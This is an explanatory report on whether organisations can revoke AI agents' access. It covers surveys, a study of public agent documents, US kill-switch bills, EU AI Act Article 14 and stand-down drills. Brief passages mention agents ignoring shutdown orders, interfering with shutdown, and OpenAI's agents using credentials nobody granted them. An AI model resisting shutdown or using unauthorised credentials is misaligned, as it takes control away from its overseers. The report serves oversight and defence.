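Small changes in wording can shift survey results a great deal. In February, Gravitee (2026) reported that 88% of firms had "experienced or suspected" a security or privacy incident involving an agent in the past year. The October figure, for respondents who had had one, was 52%. Dropping "suspected" probably explains much of the fall, since incidents are unlikely to have become so much rarer in eight months while companies were deploying more agents.

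No survey independent of vendors seems to have measured how quickly organisations can revoke an agent's access. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 285 IT and security professionals about agents' identities in 2025, but Strata, which sells identity software, paid for the project and helped write the questionnaire. *My Favorite Findings from the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) summarises what may be the closest alternative, a survey of more than 300 security professionals by two practitioners. Respondents mostly secured AI with general-purpose tools they already had, but this finding doesn't show how fast those tools could cut an agent off.

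### Routine retirement

An organisation that can't remove an agent's access when it retires the agent on a planned date is unlikely to manage it in an emergency. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* that only 9% of nearly 9,000 survey respondents had a process for retiring an agent. Postman, which sponsored the survey, sells tools for building and managing APIs.

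OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, ranks improper offboarding as the top risk for non-human identities, according to Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?*. Non-human identities are the accounts and credentials that programs use, and offboarding means removing them when the program no longer needs them. The ranking covers ordinary service accounts and API keys as well as AI agents. It reflects a judgement about which risks matter most and doesn't measure how often agents keep their access after they are retired.

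The same article, whose author works for the compliance company Sprinto, proposes recording two times for every retired agent: when somebody disabled its identity, and when anything last acted under it. If the second time is later, the agent's authority outlived its retirement. Most organisations could easily run this test on old agents now, but passing it doesn't prove that the authority ended. The test would miss a forgotten token that nobody has used since the retirement, or one that somebody used on a service with no log.

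Offboarding an agent also means removing settings that aren't credentials. IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent* gives the example of an agent with an identity in Microsoft's Entra that also works in Google Cloud. Google Cloud is set to trust Entra's tokens, and somebody has to remove that setting. One practitioner in the article recommends first reviewing the agent's last 60 days of activity to see what depends on it. That would probably catch a weekly report but could miss a job that runs once a quarter.

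### What public documents describe

*When Agents Act Unwatched* examined 63 public documents about agent systems, of which 46 were research papers and the rest mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. For each document, a researcher recorded whether certain controls were clearly present, partly described, unclear or absent. The documents were far better at describing what agents can do than how anyone would repair the results:

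| What the researcher looked for | Clearly present | Partly described | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which tools the agent acts through | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Monitoring or a record of actions | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Limits on the agent's authority | 17 | 38 | 8 | 0 |
| A check before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Recovery or rollback | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |

Rows that total 62 leave out one document to which the control didn't apply.

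A document counted as covering recovery only if it described a way to undo, compensate for, pause or otherwise repair an effect outside the agent. Retrying the same task didn't count. Two documents met this standard, both of them research papers.

These numbers measure what the documents describe, which may differ from what organisations do. A company may have a good rollback procedure that it has never published, and there is little reason for a research paper about choosing tools to discuss one. Most documents fell into the "partly described" category, often because they mentioned rollback or human review without explaining when it happens or what it covers. The researchers chose documents that were detailed enough to analyse, so the 63 don't represent agent systems in general. One person did the main coding, and the study doesn't report a completed check by a second coder.

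Recovery also differs from revocation. The study has no separate category for revoking an agent's credentials, so the figure of two is at most indirect evidence about shutdown. Still, the figure means that a customer who wants to know how a supplier would stop an agent and clean up after it will probably have to ask.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* is the most detailed of the recent proposals in the United States. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill in the House on 23 July 2026. It would cover only the largest AI companies, those that offer others a system developed with more than $100 million of computing power and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

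The Department of Homeland Security would have to require these companies to maintain the ability to do four things:

- stop inference, which means stopping the model from producing output;
- end users' access to the system;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk;
- shut the system down.

The second and third revoke a customer's permission to use the model, but not an agent's residual authority, which is its permission to use other systems.

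Suppose the refund agent from the earlier example runs on a covered model, and the government orders the company behind the model to stop inference. The agent can't make new decisions, but the shop's program still has its tokens, and the batch of refunds scheduled for midnight can still run. The model company could truthfully report that it had carried out the order. The shop would have no duty under the bill, because it is far below the revenue threshold.

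The bill has stronger requirements for proving compliance than for revoking credentials. After an emergency order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and its telemetry, notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then have to verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or another forensic review. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. But the review would check compliance with the order, and an order to stop a model doesn't require anyone to list the credentials its agents hold. The bill doesn't define telemetry, so it is unclear whether a company would have to keep authority records.

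Companies would also have to report certain incidents within 15 days, including any interference with a lawful shutdown instruction. A forgotten token that keeps working doesn't interfere with the instruction, so it might not need reporting. Incidents during structured testing are exempt. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) therefore questions whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face incident, which began in a test of an unreleased model and helped to prompt the bill.

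Garrett Gross of the security company Portnox argues in an SC Media commentary that the recent incidents were failures of access control, and that a shutdown law would act too late. Portnox sells access controls, but the bill's text supports part of his point, since it does not limit what an agent can reach before an incident.

On 26 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. If Congress doesn't pass it by then, a member will have to reintroduce it.

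### The Senate proposal and a bill about agents

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act has a similar purpose. Kennedy said it would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch, and the companies would decide when to use it. His description doesn't mention credentials or any proof that the switch works.

On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to fast-track the bill by unanimous consent, and Senator Rand Paul objected. Paul warned that an open-ended requirement could affect search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks first (Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026)). A single objection blocks such a request but doesn't defeat the bill, which could still pass in the ordinary way. There had been no reported sign of that by early December.

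The Stop Rogue AI Act may be more relevant to credentials. It would ask NIST to develop ways to discover and control agents, with guidelines on tracking them, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do. An organisation needs much of this information before it can revoke an agent's credentials. But guidelines wouldn't necessarily oblige anyone to act, and the summary in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) doesn't mention revocation. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced the bill on 9 September but had not formally introduced it a week later.

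### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires a way to stop high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Under Article 14, the people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

Those last words could matter for agents, because a regulator could argue that a system isn't in a safe state while its tokens still work and its jobs are still queued. A provider could reply that the article concerns the system's own operation and doesn't mention credentials. The provider's reading is closer to the wording, though the regulator's fits the purpose better. The article also applies only to high-risk systems, and an ordinary office assistant may well fall outside that category.

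The requirement doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and the later one is for AI built into regulated products.

| Rule | Ability to stop the system | Cancelling the agent's own credentials | Proof |
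|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (in committee) | Required of the largest companies | Not required | Confirmation and a government audit after an emergency order |
| AI Emergency Button Act (fast track blocked) | Required, as Kennedy describes it | Not in his description | Not in his description |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (announced) | Guidelines on controlling agents | Not in the published summary | Guidelines on monitoring |
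| EU AI Act, Article 14 (not yet applicable) | Required for high-risk systems | Not mentioned, though "safe state" might cover it | Other articles require an assessment of the system before sale |

None of the four clearly requires an organisation to cancel the credentials that its agent holds on other systems.

### What a stand-down drill would prove

The stand-down drill proposed in Homeland Security News Wire comes closer to filling this gap, because it checks that agents have lost their access as well as stopped working. The article recommends that organisations, particularly those in national security and critical infrastructure, withhold access to systems until they are sure that their agents obey an order to stop. The drill would therefore need test accounts, so that the agents have some access to revoke.

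An obedient agent can make a drill look more successful than it was. If the refund agent stops as soon as the shutdown order arrives, the drill doesn't show whether the payment service would have refused the agent's next request. The organisation therefore has to test the credentials separately, and should also run the drill with an agent that ignores the order.

Testing also has to start as soon as the drill begins, or a token's expiry could be mistaken for its revocation. If the drill begins at 15:00 and the agent's token expires at 16:00, a service first tested at 17:00 will refuse the token whether or not anyone revoked it. Monitoring has to continue past midnight to see whether the scheduled refunds run. An organisation that records when each service first refuses each credential would also have a measured answer to Gravitee's question about revoking access within an hour.

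A successful drill shows that the agents stopped and the services refused the tested credentials on that day and in that configuration. If somebody connects a new service the following week, the result no longer covers everything the agent can reach. Repeating the drill helps only modestly. After 20 successful drills and no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14% at the 95% confidence level, even if every drill accurately reproduces a real emergency.

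A drill may miss some of what happens in a real emergency. OpenAI's agents used credentials that nobody had given them, so a drill that tested only the credentials on an official list would have missed those. To test whether responders can handle this, the organisation could leave an extra test credential where the agents are likely to find it, without telling the responders, and see whether anyone revokes it.
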